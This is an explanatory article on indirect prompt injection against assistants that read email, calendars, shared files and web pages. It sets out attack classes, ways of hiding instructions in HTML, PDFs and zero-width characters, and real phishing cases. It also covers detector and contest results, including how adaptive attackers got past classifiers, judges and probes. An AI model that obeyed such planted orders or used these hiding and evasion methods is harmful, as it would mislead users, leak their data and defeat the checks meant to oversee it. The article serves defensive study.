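# Prompt injection through retrieved documents and emails: the kinds of attack and the defences shown to work against each

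## How an assistant that reads mail and documents can be given orders by them

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model to read text from outside sources. The attacker writes an email, shared file or web page worded to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The attacker needs no account on the system and at most has to send the user an email. The most exposed systems are retrieval-augmented assistants, in which a language model answers after a search step has fetched emails, files or web pages for it to read.

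The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first meant a user typing instructions that overrode those of an application's developer. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt, which they named indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4, and against applications they had built. In the passive attacks they described, the attacker plants text on a web page or in a code repository and waits for a search to retrieve it. They counted email as an active route because the attacker can send the text straight to a chosen person's assistant. They also foresaw that an assistant able to both read and send mail could spread an injected message from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was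 possible but did not establish how often it would work.

Criminals have since started using the method. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions, meant to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

### One request, from question to answer

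For example, an employee named Dana might have an assistant that can search her mail, calendar and shared files and send email in her name. She asks it, "Where do we stand on the lease for the Leeds office?"

Before the user asks anything, indexing software cuts every email and file into chunks. An embedding model, usually a smaller neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. Texts close in meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks blur the main point of a passage and small ones break up its sense. For security, it matters more that an email from a stranger goes through the same steps as a memo from the finance director and is kept in the same form in the same store.

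Dana's question now passes through the embedding model too and becomes a vector $q$. The retriever, the component that picks a few items out of the store, scores each stored vector $d$ against it. The usual score, which Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, also adopt, is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q^{\top}d}{\lVert q\rVert_2\,\lVert d\rVert_2}$$

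The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. With toy vectors of two numbers each, $q=(3,4)$ and $d=(4,3)$ score 24/25, or 0.96, while $q=(3,4)$ and $d=(4,-3)$ score 0. Doubling the first $d$ to $(8,6)$ leaves its score at 0.96.

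The retriever returns the $K$ items with the highest scores; Chang and colleagues set $K$ at 5 in their experiments. With that setting, a new email is retrieved if it scores above the fifth-best item already in the store, which is easier on a subject Dana has barely discussed than on one that fills her mailbox. The score does not depend on who wrote an item or whether Dana has ever heard of them. A developer who wants those facts to count has to add a separate filter.

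Many systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate more closely and reorders the list. The reranker is often a language model, in which case it processes a stranger's text before the answering model does.

Suppose the five items that remain are two emails from the landlord's agent, a draft lease from the shared files, a calendar entry for a site visit, and an email from an address Dana does not know. The software joins them to the developer's system instructions and Dana's question to form the context, which is everything the model reads for one answer. The model then writes a summary. If Dana had also asked for a copy to go to the finance director, the model would also have produced a tool call, which is a structured line of text naming an action, a recipient and a message. Other software carries out the call. An ordinary tool call does not record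 which part of the context prompted it. The mail software receives a valid request from Dana's assistant and sends the message.

### Why text to report on can become text to obey

A person looking at that context could easily tell Dana's question from the stranger's email, but the model has much less information for telling them apart. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture in which the system instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message reach the model as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. No mechanism at run time separates the trusted tokens from the untrusted ones.

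Developers use role markers, which are reserved tokens or tags, to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant itself or a tool. Models are trained to give each source a different level of authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output, such as the results of a mailbox search, as information and not as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside four models to investigate whether models keep these roles distinct.

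The researchers took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in five different role markers in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker was used. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. They then sampled 200 real conversations and relabelled what users had written as tool output, the label a retrieved email would normally carry. If the label determined how the model represented the text, the classifier's "user" reading should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the "tool" reading never rose above 20%, so text that sounded like a user still registered as user text despite its label.

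The "user" reading also predicted whether an attack would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak a file while it summarised a web page, the attack worked 2% of the time where the planted command had the lowest "user" readings and 70% of the time where it had the highest. Only the text around the command varied. The relation held after the researchers controlled for the role that this text claimed, which makes it less likely that some framings persuaded the model for an unrelated reason. The models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

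A model may resist a planted command because it identifies the text as tool output, in which case the phrasing should make no difference. Or it may resist because the command resembles attacks seen in training, so a new phrasing may get through. Ye and colleagues conclude that present defences depend mostly on this resemblance. If they are right, an assistant that ignores every well-known injection may still follow an unfamiliar one.

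### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers who meet this problem for the first time tend to notice its resemblance to SQL injection, which has affected websites since the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's form entry into its own code, a visitor who types code where a name should go can change what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it, and the database engine never runs that value as a command.

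The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in December 2025 that the fix for SQL injection works only because databases already handle commands and values differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it processes instructions and quoted text in the same way. Developers can train the model to put instructions above data, mark the data more clearly, or screen it for injections, but David C argues that all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

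The article proposes a different comparison, to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. Dana's assistant fits this description well, because it may read all her mail and write to anyone, while the stranger whose email it has just retrieved may do neither. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The realistic aim is therefore to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and a language model may be unsuitable for tasks that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

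This argument applies to current models, and it concludes only that prompt injection *may* never have a complete cure. Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model turns a word into the same internal vector whether the word is in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of the data, so that the two kinds of text differ from the moment they enter the model. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training, which is evidence against the confusion being unavoidable. However, *ASIDE* only improves a score, and so offers much less than a parameterised query, which protects against every possible input.

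SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites had guarded against the flaw. David C expects a similar wave of prompt injection attacks if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for the risk.

### Four decisions an attacker can corrupt

To answer Dana's question properly, the assistant must read the right items, attribute each part of the context to the right source, do what she asked, and use only the data and powers that her request calls for. Text from outside can corrupt each of these steps, and the published attacks fall into four classes, one for each step.

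**Orders in the text** interfere with the assistant's decision about what to do. The unknown sender's email mixes plausible sentences about the lease with an instruction meant for the assistant, perhaps to report a disputed rent increase as settled. If the model complies, Dana reads a false summary. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's model to approve it. An order can also read like a normal request from a colleague. Office mail consists largely of people asking each other to do things, so the presence of a request gives a detector little evidence of an attack.

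**Imitation of system formatting** misleads the assistant about who is speaking. The email contains text formatted to look as if the retrieved material has ended and a new message from Dana, or from the system, has begun. This can succeed even when the software strips the genuine reserved tokens from incoming mail, and the experiments on role markers suggest why. In those experiments, a plain-text claim about who is speaking also shifted the models' internal readings.

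**Manipulation of retrieval and ranking** changes which items the assistant reads. The attacker writes an email that scores higher for questions about the lease than the messages from the landlord's agent. The email need not contain any instruction, since a wrong figure in the top-ranked item may be enough. Only five places are available, so a planted item that gets in also pushes a genuine one out. Dana would have no way of noticing that a message was missing from her summary.

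**Widening of access**, or scope violation, happens when untrusted text causes the assistant to use data or powers that the user's request did not call for. Dana asked about a lease, but the text leads the assistant to open a salary file or copy something from her inbox into an outgoing message. If private data reaches an outsider as a result, this is exfiltration. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made it possible to extract sensitive data with a single email, without any action by the user.

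Greshake and colleagues sort attacks by the harm they do, such as fraud, intrusion or the theft of information, because they wanted categories that would outlast particular techniques. Mu and colleagues sort them by the component under attack. Sorting by the decision an attack corrupts is more useful for choosing defences, because a defence usually protects one decision and leaves the others exposed. A filter that catches planted orders will pass an email whose only fault is a false figure. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail closes one route for stealing data but does not make Dana's summary more accurate.

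Real attacks often combine the classes, and to some extent they have to. Mu and colleagues note that a poisoned document must both resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to return it and sway the model that reads it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated email assistant, in which leading entrants joined planted orders to imitated role markers and used subject lines to make retrieval more likely. Combining classes makes an attack stronger, but it also gives the defender more than one place to stop it. The defender can keep the order out of the model's context, or limit the harm from an order the model follows by denying the assistant the power to carry it out.

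### Measuring attacks and defences

The basic measure is the **attack success rate**, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal under stated test conditions. Those conditions can greatly change what the rate means. Chang and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations ensured that the malicious text was in the context, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email when the latest email is the attack. A rate obtained that way measures what happens after retrieval and gives little indication of how often Dana's question about the lease would retrieve the text.

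A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Attempts against the same assistant are rarely fully independent, so the true figure may be lower, or higher if the attacker learns from failures.

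Evaluating a detector requires two further measures: **recall**, the share of real attacks it flags, and the **false positive rate**, the share of harmless items it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Suppose Dana's department receives 10,000 emails, ten of which are attacks, and runs a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The detector flags nine of the ten attacks and about 500 harmless emails. With about 55 false alarms for every real attack, anyone checking the flagged emails would probably give up.

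The better evaluations report both attack success and false positives. Ahmed and colleagues tested a three-layer defence on 5,080 samples and reported that it cut the average attack success rate on three models from 71.4% to 11.3%, while wrongly flagging 4.8% of harmless items.

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, whereas in an **adaptive attack** the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

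Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers ample computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model, as is standard practice in security research. A criminal who sends the same phishing email to thousands of addresses has neither, so the study's figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an ordinary mailbox. But the gap between the two sets of results shows that a near-zero score on a static list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure, particularly for an organisation that a capable attacker has reason to single out.

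Many published scores come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite that gives an assistant 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. One environment is a workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive, much like Dana's. The suite pairs these tasks with attackers' goals and plants text in the material that the assistant's tools return, which produces 629 security cases. It measures how many tasks the assistant completes when nobody attacks it, how often it completes them correctly under attack, and the targeted attack success rate, which is the share of security cases in which the assistant carries out the attacker's goal.

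## Finding out who can write to what the assistant reads

Anyone responsible for an assistant should begin by listing every source it reads, because an outsider attacking through retrieved text must be able to write to one of them. For each source, the list should record who can write to it, whether anything verifies the writer's identity, and whether a person who opens an item sees the same text that the model receives.

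Tool settings and access permissions contain most of the information about who can write to what the assistant reads. To check whether the model receives the same text that a person sees, someone can open a real email or file in the usual program and compare it with a log of the exact text the software placed in the model's context. Documentation seldom describes text extraction in enough detail to replace this test.

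Suppose that Dana's assistant can also search the web and open attachments. Its list might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Does anything verify the writer? | Does Dana see what the model receives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who has her address | Usually the sending domain, rarely the person | Not always: an email can contain text that her mail program does not display |
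| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send her an invitation | As for email | Often only the title, unless she opens the entry |
| Shared files | Colleagues and guests with editing rights, and the authors of anything they paste in or upload | A login verifies the person who saved the file, not its author | Not always: files can contain comments, metadata and invisible text |
| Web results | Anyone who runs a website or can post on one | No | Rarely: she reads the assistant's answer, not the page |
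| Attachments | The sender, or whoever wrote the file that the sender passed on | Only through the email that carried it | Not always: a PDF can contain text that the page does not show |

Outsiders can add entries to a calendar by sending invitations, which is easy to overlook because people think of a calendar as something they fill in themselves. Screenshots in *Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, show an outsider's invitation in the recipient's calendar before the recipient had accepted it, so ignoring an invitation may not keep the assistant from reading it.

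Shared files are harder to classify. A colleague may have saved the draft lease in Dana's shared files from an attachment sent by the landlord's solicitor. The file store would then show the colleague as the owner, although an outsider wrote the text. The list should therefore record how files enter each folder as well as who has access to it.

### Why internal mail is not automatically safe

Email authentication gives only limited support for trusting mail from the organisation's own addresses and checking just the rest. It lets the receiving server check that a domain's owner has authorised the server that sent the message, but it does not identify who wrote the message or examine what it contains.

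The phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026 would have defeated such a shortcut. Mascellino reported that it looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Its "From" and "To" fields gave the same mailbox, it came from a public-sector domain, and it had a trusted spam confidence score (a mail filter's rating of how likely a message is to be spam). These features helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

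An attacker who takes over a colleague's account can also send mail that passes every authentication check, because it comes from the organisation's server. Even without a compromised account, an outsider's words can arrive from an internal address, for example when a colleague forwards a supplier's email or the company website turns a visitor's enquiry into a message to the sales team. An internal address is reasonable evidence that a message is lower risk, but the assistant should still treat the text as untrusted unless the organisation knows that nobody outside could have written any of it.

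### What a person sees and what the model receives

Web pages and most formatted emails are written in HTML, which combines text with instructions for displaying it. Browsers and mail programs follow those instructions, but the software that prepares text for a language model may ignore them and extract the text directly, including words the instructions would have hidden on screen.

Barracuda found four common ways of hiding instructions in emails. Attackers put text in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, or use styling to make it invisible. They also encode it as what looks like a meaningless string of letters and digits, or use zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email. Two assistants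 connected to the same mailbox could therefore differ in exposure.

PDFs have the same weakness. A PDF stores text as drawing commands, which can place words beyond the edge of the page or draw them in white on a white background. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes many such methods in PDFs and web pages and concludes that a detector should not depend on recognising any one of them.

Hidden text is a good reason to suspect an email, but it is weak evidence that the sender was targeting an AI assistant, because hidden text in email is older than assistants and is also used to evade security filters. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found substantial invisible text, typically copied from legitimate sources, in 15% of the phishing emails in its sample. An email can also carry both a plain-text and an HTML version of its message, and 21% of the sample paired a harmless plain-text version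 with an HTML version meant for the victim. Software that read only the plain text therefore missed the message shown on the screen. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), records a Barracuda count of more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless hidden text to get past security filters.

Getting text to the model is also not enough if the model cannot read it. Graves (2026) tested this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* by inserting instructions encoded in invisible characters into trivia questions. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 graded answers. Without tools or a hint that anything was hidden, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. It approached 100% for some models only when they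 had the tool and were also told in the prompt that certain characters concealed an instruction.

Graves treats the conditions without hints as the realistic ones for an attacker who controls only a document or an email. Going by these results, invisible characters are less dangerous to an assistant that only summarises mail than to one that can also run code. But all five models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may decode such text more readily.

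### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

The obvious remedy is to remove any content a person would not see. HTML cleaning keeps the text a browser would display and discards comments, metadata and hidden text. Unicode normalisation deletes invisible characters and replaces some lookalike characters with ordinary ones. Encoded data needs separate handling, because ordinary emails use the same encodings for images and attachments.

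Cleaning has to happen before a document is flattened into plain text, but many systems inspect it only afterwards. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that flattening can discard the positions, fonts and drawing modes that would have exposed a hidden passage. They built 29,322 test PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a published injection detector, missed most of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the file's structure classified 95.9% of files correctly in a test that paired each injected file with a harmless near-copy. The researchers produced all the PDFs with their own generator and do not claim that the detector would do as well on real files.

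Models also seem to follow injections more often when a page is flattened to plain text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to summarise real web pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. Part of that gap could come from HTML pages being too long for the models to handle, since a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors. But a compact outline of the displayed page also produced a rate of 1.1%, with far fewer errors. The likelier explanation is that models use signs that text was hidden, which plain text removes.

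Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much cleaning helps. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, hid instructions in them in five ways, and ran them through a retrieval-augmented system with open-weight models. These are their attack success rates, in per cent:

| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation | Both, plus required citations |
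|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Each kind of cleaning works on the hiding places it was designed for and does almost nothing elsewhere, so a system needs both. The last column also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, so cleaning accounts for only part of the fall to 4.7%. The models were small or old by current standards, so the differences between columns are a better guide to current systems than the percentages.

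HTML cleaning added about 3% to the time per query, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5%, and the two together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. But Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character breaks some emoji and the scripts of several Indian languages, and recommends removing only the patterns that carry hidden messages.

Cleaning does not remove instructions that anyone can see. Guo and Wei found that plainly visible commands in the body of the page made up 49% of the attacks that still worked with all their defences on. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated system for screening job applications. After three stages of filtering, 16.7% of attacks still worked, and every planted instruction that escaped detection was visible. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, who must give up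 concealment to get past the filter.

That dilemma is real when a recruiter reads the CV, but it matters much less in a mailbox, because Dana uses the assistant so that she doesn't have to read everything. A stranger's email could ask, in ordinary visible text, for the rent increase to be recorded as agreed, and Dana might never open the message.

Barach also reports that fencing off the applicant's text and telling the model to treat it as data stopped every attack. This result comes from the design of the test, because the simulated model was a program that looked for commands only outside the fence. Real models often fail to respect such boundaries, as Ye and colleagues showed with relabelled text.

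Cleaning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and lets a person checking an item see roughly what the model received. It does not remove visible instructions, so detectors and limits on what the assistant can do are still needed for those. Removing imitation role markers requires a separate step.

### What people have found outside laboratories

Most published attacks are demonstrations by researchers on systems they control or have permission to test. Evidence that outsiders are using such attacks comes from scans of the public web and from security companies.

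The largest scan is the April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then grouped similar matches and reviewed them to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine injections, found on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) and only 285 hosts. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

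Few of them resemble an attack on someone like Dana. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, and under 2% came from visitors' comments. In the full collection, the most common aim, with 8,894 cases, was to disrupt any AI system reading the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 injections meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. Some injections had more than one aim.

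A further 1,521 tried to improve someone's reputation, for instance by demanding positive reviews or favourable treatment of a product, and these could distort an assistant's answer. Only 13 tried to extract data. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Just over half of all the injections were in response headers, technical fields that a server sends along with a page, so an assistant given only the page's text would not receive them.

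The true number is certainly higher, because a search for known English phrases misses new wordings, other languages and text inside images. The study also did not cover email or private file stores. Injections may be much more common where the writer has something to gain from a particular reader. Barach cites a commercial screening company's finding that around 1% of about 200,000 real CVs it collected contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate per web page, although the two studies used different methods.

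Google scanned Common Crawl with a similar approach and reported in April 2026 that most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts at search promotion or efforts to deter AI systems. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small base.

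The best-documented email case is the one Barracuda described. The message offered its human reader a password-protected attachment and included the password. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware. If the recipient ignored the message, hidden instructions were meant to make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

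This is evidence that real criminals have tried such attacks. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and describes no victim whose assistant followed the injected instructions. Both press accounts rely on Barracuda, which sells email security.

The evidence for criminal tools also comes from a single company. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents, based on Proofpoint's research from the month before. Proofpoint, which also sells email security, had found sellers on closed forums advertising tools that generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month.

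An advertisement for a tool doesn't show how well the tool works. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. It had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or at scale, and suggested that they have little reason to change methods while deceiving people directly is still profitable. It expects more of them to switch as AI applications spread and give them more to attack.

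## Orders written in an email or document, and how well they are detected

Cleaning removes text that a person would not see, so the planted orders that survive it are ones Dana could read if she opened the email. Some are blunt commands addressed to the AI model, telling it to drop its instructions or carry out some technical step. Colleagues rarely write to each other like that, so the wording reveals the attack. On AgentDojo, whose attacks follow a few fixed templates, a simple text classifier reduces attack success to 8%.

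Other planted orders look like ordinary office requests, such as a polite request to confirm a meeting or forward a figure. These are much harder to detect because genuine requests, which are mostly meant for the human reader, may use the same words. Suppose the landlord's agent asks Dana to confirm the new rent by Friday. The assistant should tell Dana about the request rather than confirm the rent itself. A detector would have to work out who should act on the request and whether Dana has agreed to it, and the email may not contain either fact.

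A detector that learns the vocabulary of attacks will also flag harmless text that shares it. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector on two large collections of attacks and then ran it on NotInject, a set of harmless texts containing words typical of injections. It flagged 65.2% of them. When the researchers added examples from NotInject to the training data, the rate on the remaining examples fell to 0.6%. Raising the threshold worked far less well. At a false positive rate of about 5%, one of their detectors caught only 36.9% of the attacks in another test set.

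### A contest against a simulated email assistant

The most detailed public evidence on planted orders in email comes from LLMail-Inject, a contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues organised. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Each submission was an email meant to make a simulated assistant send a particular message to a particular address when its user had not asked it to send anything.

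Participants never saw the assistant's answer, but after each attempt the contest website showed them whether the retriever had returned their email, whether the email had got past the detector, whether the assistant had called the email tool, and whether the recipient and message were right. The organisers withheld the system prompt and the exact name of the tool, but they explained how every defence worked, offered prize money and did not penalise failed attempts. Participants therefore knew more than most criminals would about a company's assistant, although a criminal could learn a good deal from public documentation.

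The contest had four retrieval levels:

| Level | What the user asked for | What the assistant read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two most recent emails | Both emails, with the attacker's last |
| 2 | A summary of the ten most recent emails | All ten, with the attacker's in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a named project | The ten emails the retriever judged most relevant |
| 4 | Information about a budget | The ten most relevant emails, one of which held a confidential profit forecast |

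On levels 3 and 4, the attacker's email first had to be selected as one of the ten emails. On level 4, the assistant also had to copy the forecast into its outgoing message, so that level tested exfiltration.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model, or GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI. Each model was tested with five defences at each of the four levels, giving 40 combinations. Three defences were detectors: a text classifier, an LLM judge and a probe of a model's internal activity. The fourth was spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and the fifth combined the other four.

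For the second phase, the organisers used only levels 1 and 2 and strengthened the defences. They updated the detectors, added warnings to the system prompt and stripped special tokens from incoming emails. They also introduced a blocklist of sentences from successful first-phase attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote paraphrases of each sentence, and the blocklist rejected any new sentence that was as close in meaning to the original as those paraphrases were. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only for paraphrases from the same source, so it does not cover attacks that a person rewords differently.

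### Where the attacks failed

Participants made about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, and the retriever returned about 362,000 of them. The table shows what happened to those emails in the remaining steps, split by whether a detector flagged them. The percentages are shares of the first row.

| | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails retrieved | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
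| Recipient also correct | 6,100 (3%) | 28,600 (16%) |
| Message also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (12%) |

Only the 3,000 emails at the bottom of the "Undetected" column were complete successes, less than 1% of all submissions. The detected emails were nearly five times as likely to trigger the tool as the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that wording that evades a detector tends to be less effective on the assistant.

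The trade-off is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. All submissions against spotlighting alone count as undetected because those levels had no detector, and spotlighting makes tool calls rarer. Some participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defences would react. Both groups add emails to the "Undetected" column that were unlikely to trigger a tool call.

Phi-3 would follow direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually worked only when the email seemed to fit the task its user had set. GPT-4o-mini was also hardest to attack on level 1, where it read just two emails. A longer context may make a model easier to mislead, but the attacker's email was also in a different position on that level, so the contest results do not show which explanation is right.

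### How three kinds of detector decide

A **text classifier** is usually a small model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled as attacks or harmless. It scores each new text and flags any that score above a threshold. The contest used Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product trained on private data. A classifier is fast and takes little compute, but it scores an email mainly on how closely it resembles the training examples, and it is seldom given the user's request to compare with the email.

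An **LLM judge** is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to look for injections. The contest's judge was told that business emails often contain requests for the user and that these are generally safe. It had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, so it could consider who a request was for. For the second phase, the organisers had a language model improve the judge's instructions using the attacks that had fooled the judge. Because a judge also reads the attacker's text, an attacker can try to influence its verdict.

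An **activation probe** ignores the wording and examines what reading the email does to a model. The contest used TaskTracker, which several of its organisers had introduced in *Get my drift?* (2024). A language model first processes the user's request $r$ alone, and the software records the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, $h(r)$. The model then processes the request together with the email $e$, and the software records $h(r,e)$. The difference between them captures how the email changed the model's state:

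$$\Delta = h(r,e)-h(r)$$

The probe multiplies each number in $\Delta$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and flags the email if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if $\Delta$ is $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and the weights are $(2,\,-1)$, the total is $0.8$. The idea is that an email giving the model a new task shifts $\Delta$ in a recognisable direction, while one that only supplies information leaves the task unchanged.

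TaskTracker needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies selling closed models do not normally provide. But it can probe a different model from the one that answers. In the contest, open models from the Phi family screened emails for GPT-4o-mini.

### What each detector caught

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every detector on all the distinct attacks that had triggered the email tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The last two columns of the table, which come from the first phase of the live contest, show the share of teams that eventually beat each detector on level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success across all levels.

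| Detector | Recall, phase 1 | Recall, phase 2 | Teams that got through | Attempts before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% | 60% | 89 |
| Text classifier, second version | 67.8% | 48.7% | | |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 44% | 159 |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% | | |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | | |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 |

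The text classifier was the weakest of the three by every measure. Its recall fell on the second-phase attacks, which suggests that participants had learned to write emails that look harmless. TaskTracker's recall rose on the same attacks, so emails worded well enough to get past a classifier evidently still changed the model's state in a way the probe could detect.

The judge's results depended heavily on the test. It caught 99.4% of the stored attacks, but 32% of the teams that attacked it at level 4 got past it. Participants had written most of the stored attacks with some other defence in mind, whereas the successful teams kept revising their emails until one got past the judge. The 32% figure is more informative for someone who expects a determined attacker.

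The attempt counts also need careful interpretation, because they leave out teams that never succeeded and vary so much that the standard deviation exceeds the average for every detector. Sending five hundred suspicious emails to one employee would attract attention, though an attacker could avoid this by practising on a copy of the assistant first.

**Stacking** means running several detectors and flagging an email if any of them does. The first text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 together caught 89.0% of the first-phase attacks. They would have caught 90.5% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they missed the same emails slightly more often than chance. Even so, the classifier caught just over half of the attacks that TaskTracker missed. The judge alone had a recall of 99.4%, and adding the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker raised it to 99.8%.

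Combining defences made more difference against live attackers, who had to get a single email past every defence. With all the defences active, only 17% of teams succeeded at level 4, and none did in the second phase when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant.

Stacking the detectors raises more false alarms. The organisers tested them on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. At the contest's thresholds, the text classifier flagged none of the emails, the judge flagged 5.0%, and TaskTracker flagged 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on the model. The stack flagged 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for real use without further tuning. A company that already runs a good judge would therefore double its false alarms for a small gain in recall, so the extra detectors are worthwhile mainly if it expects attackers who adapt.

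The judge also uses the most compute of the detectors, because a full language model has to process every email. TaskTracker needs a language model too, but it only measures the model's internal activity, so the model does not have to write out any reasoning.

### How the attacks work on later models

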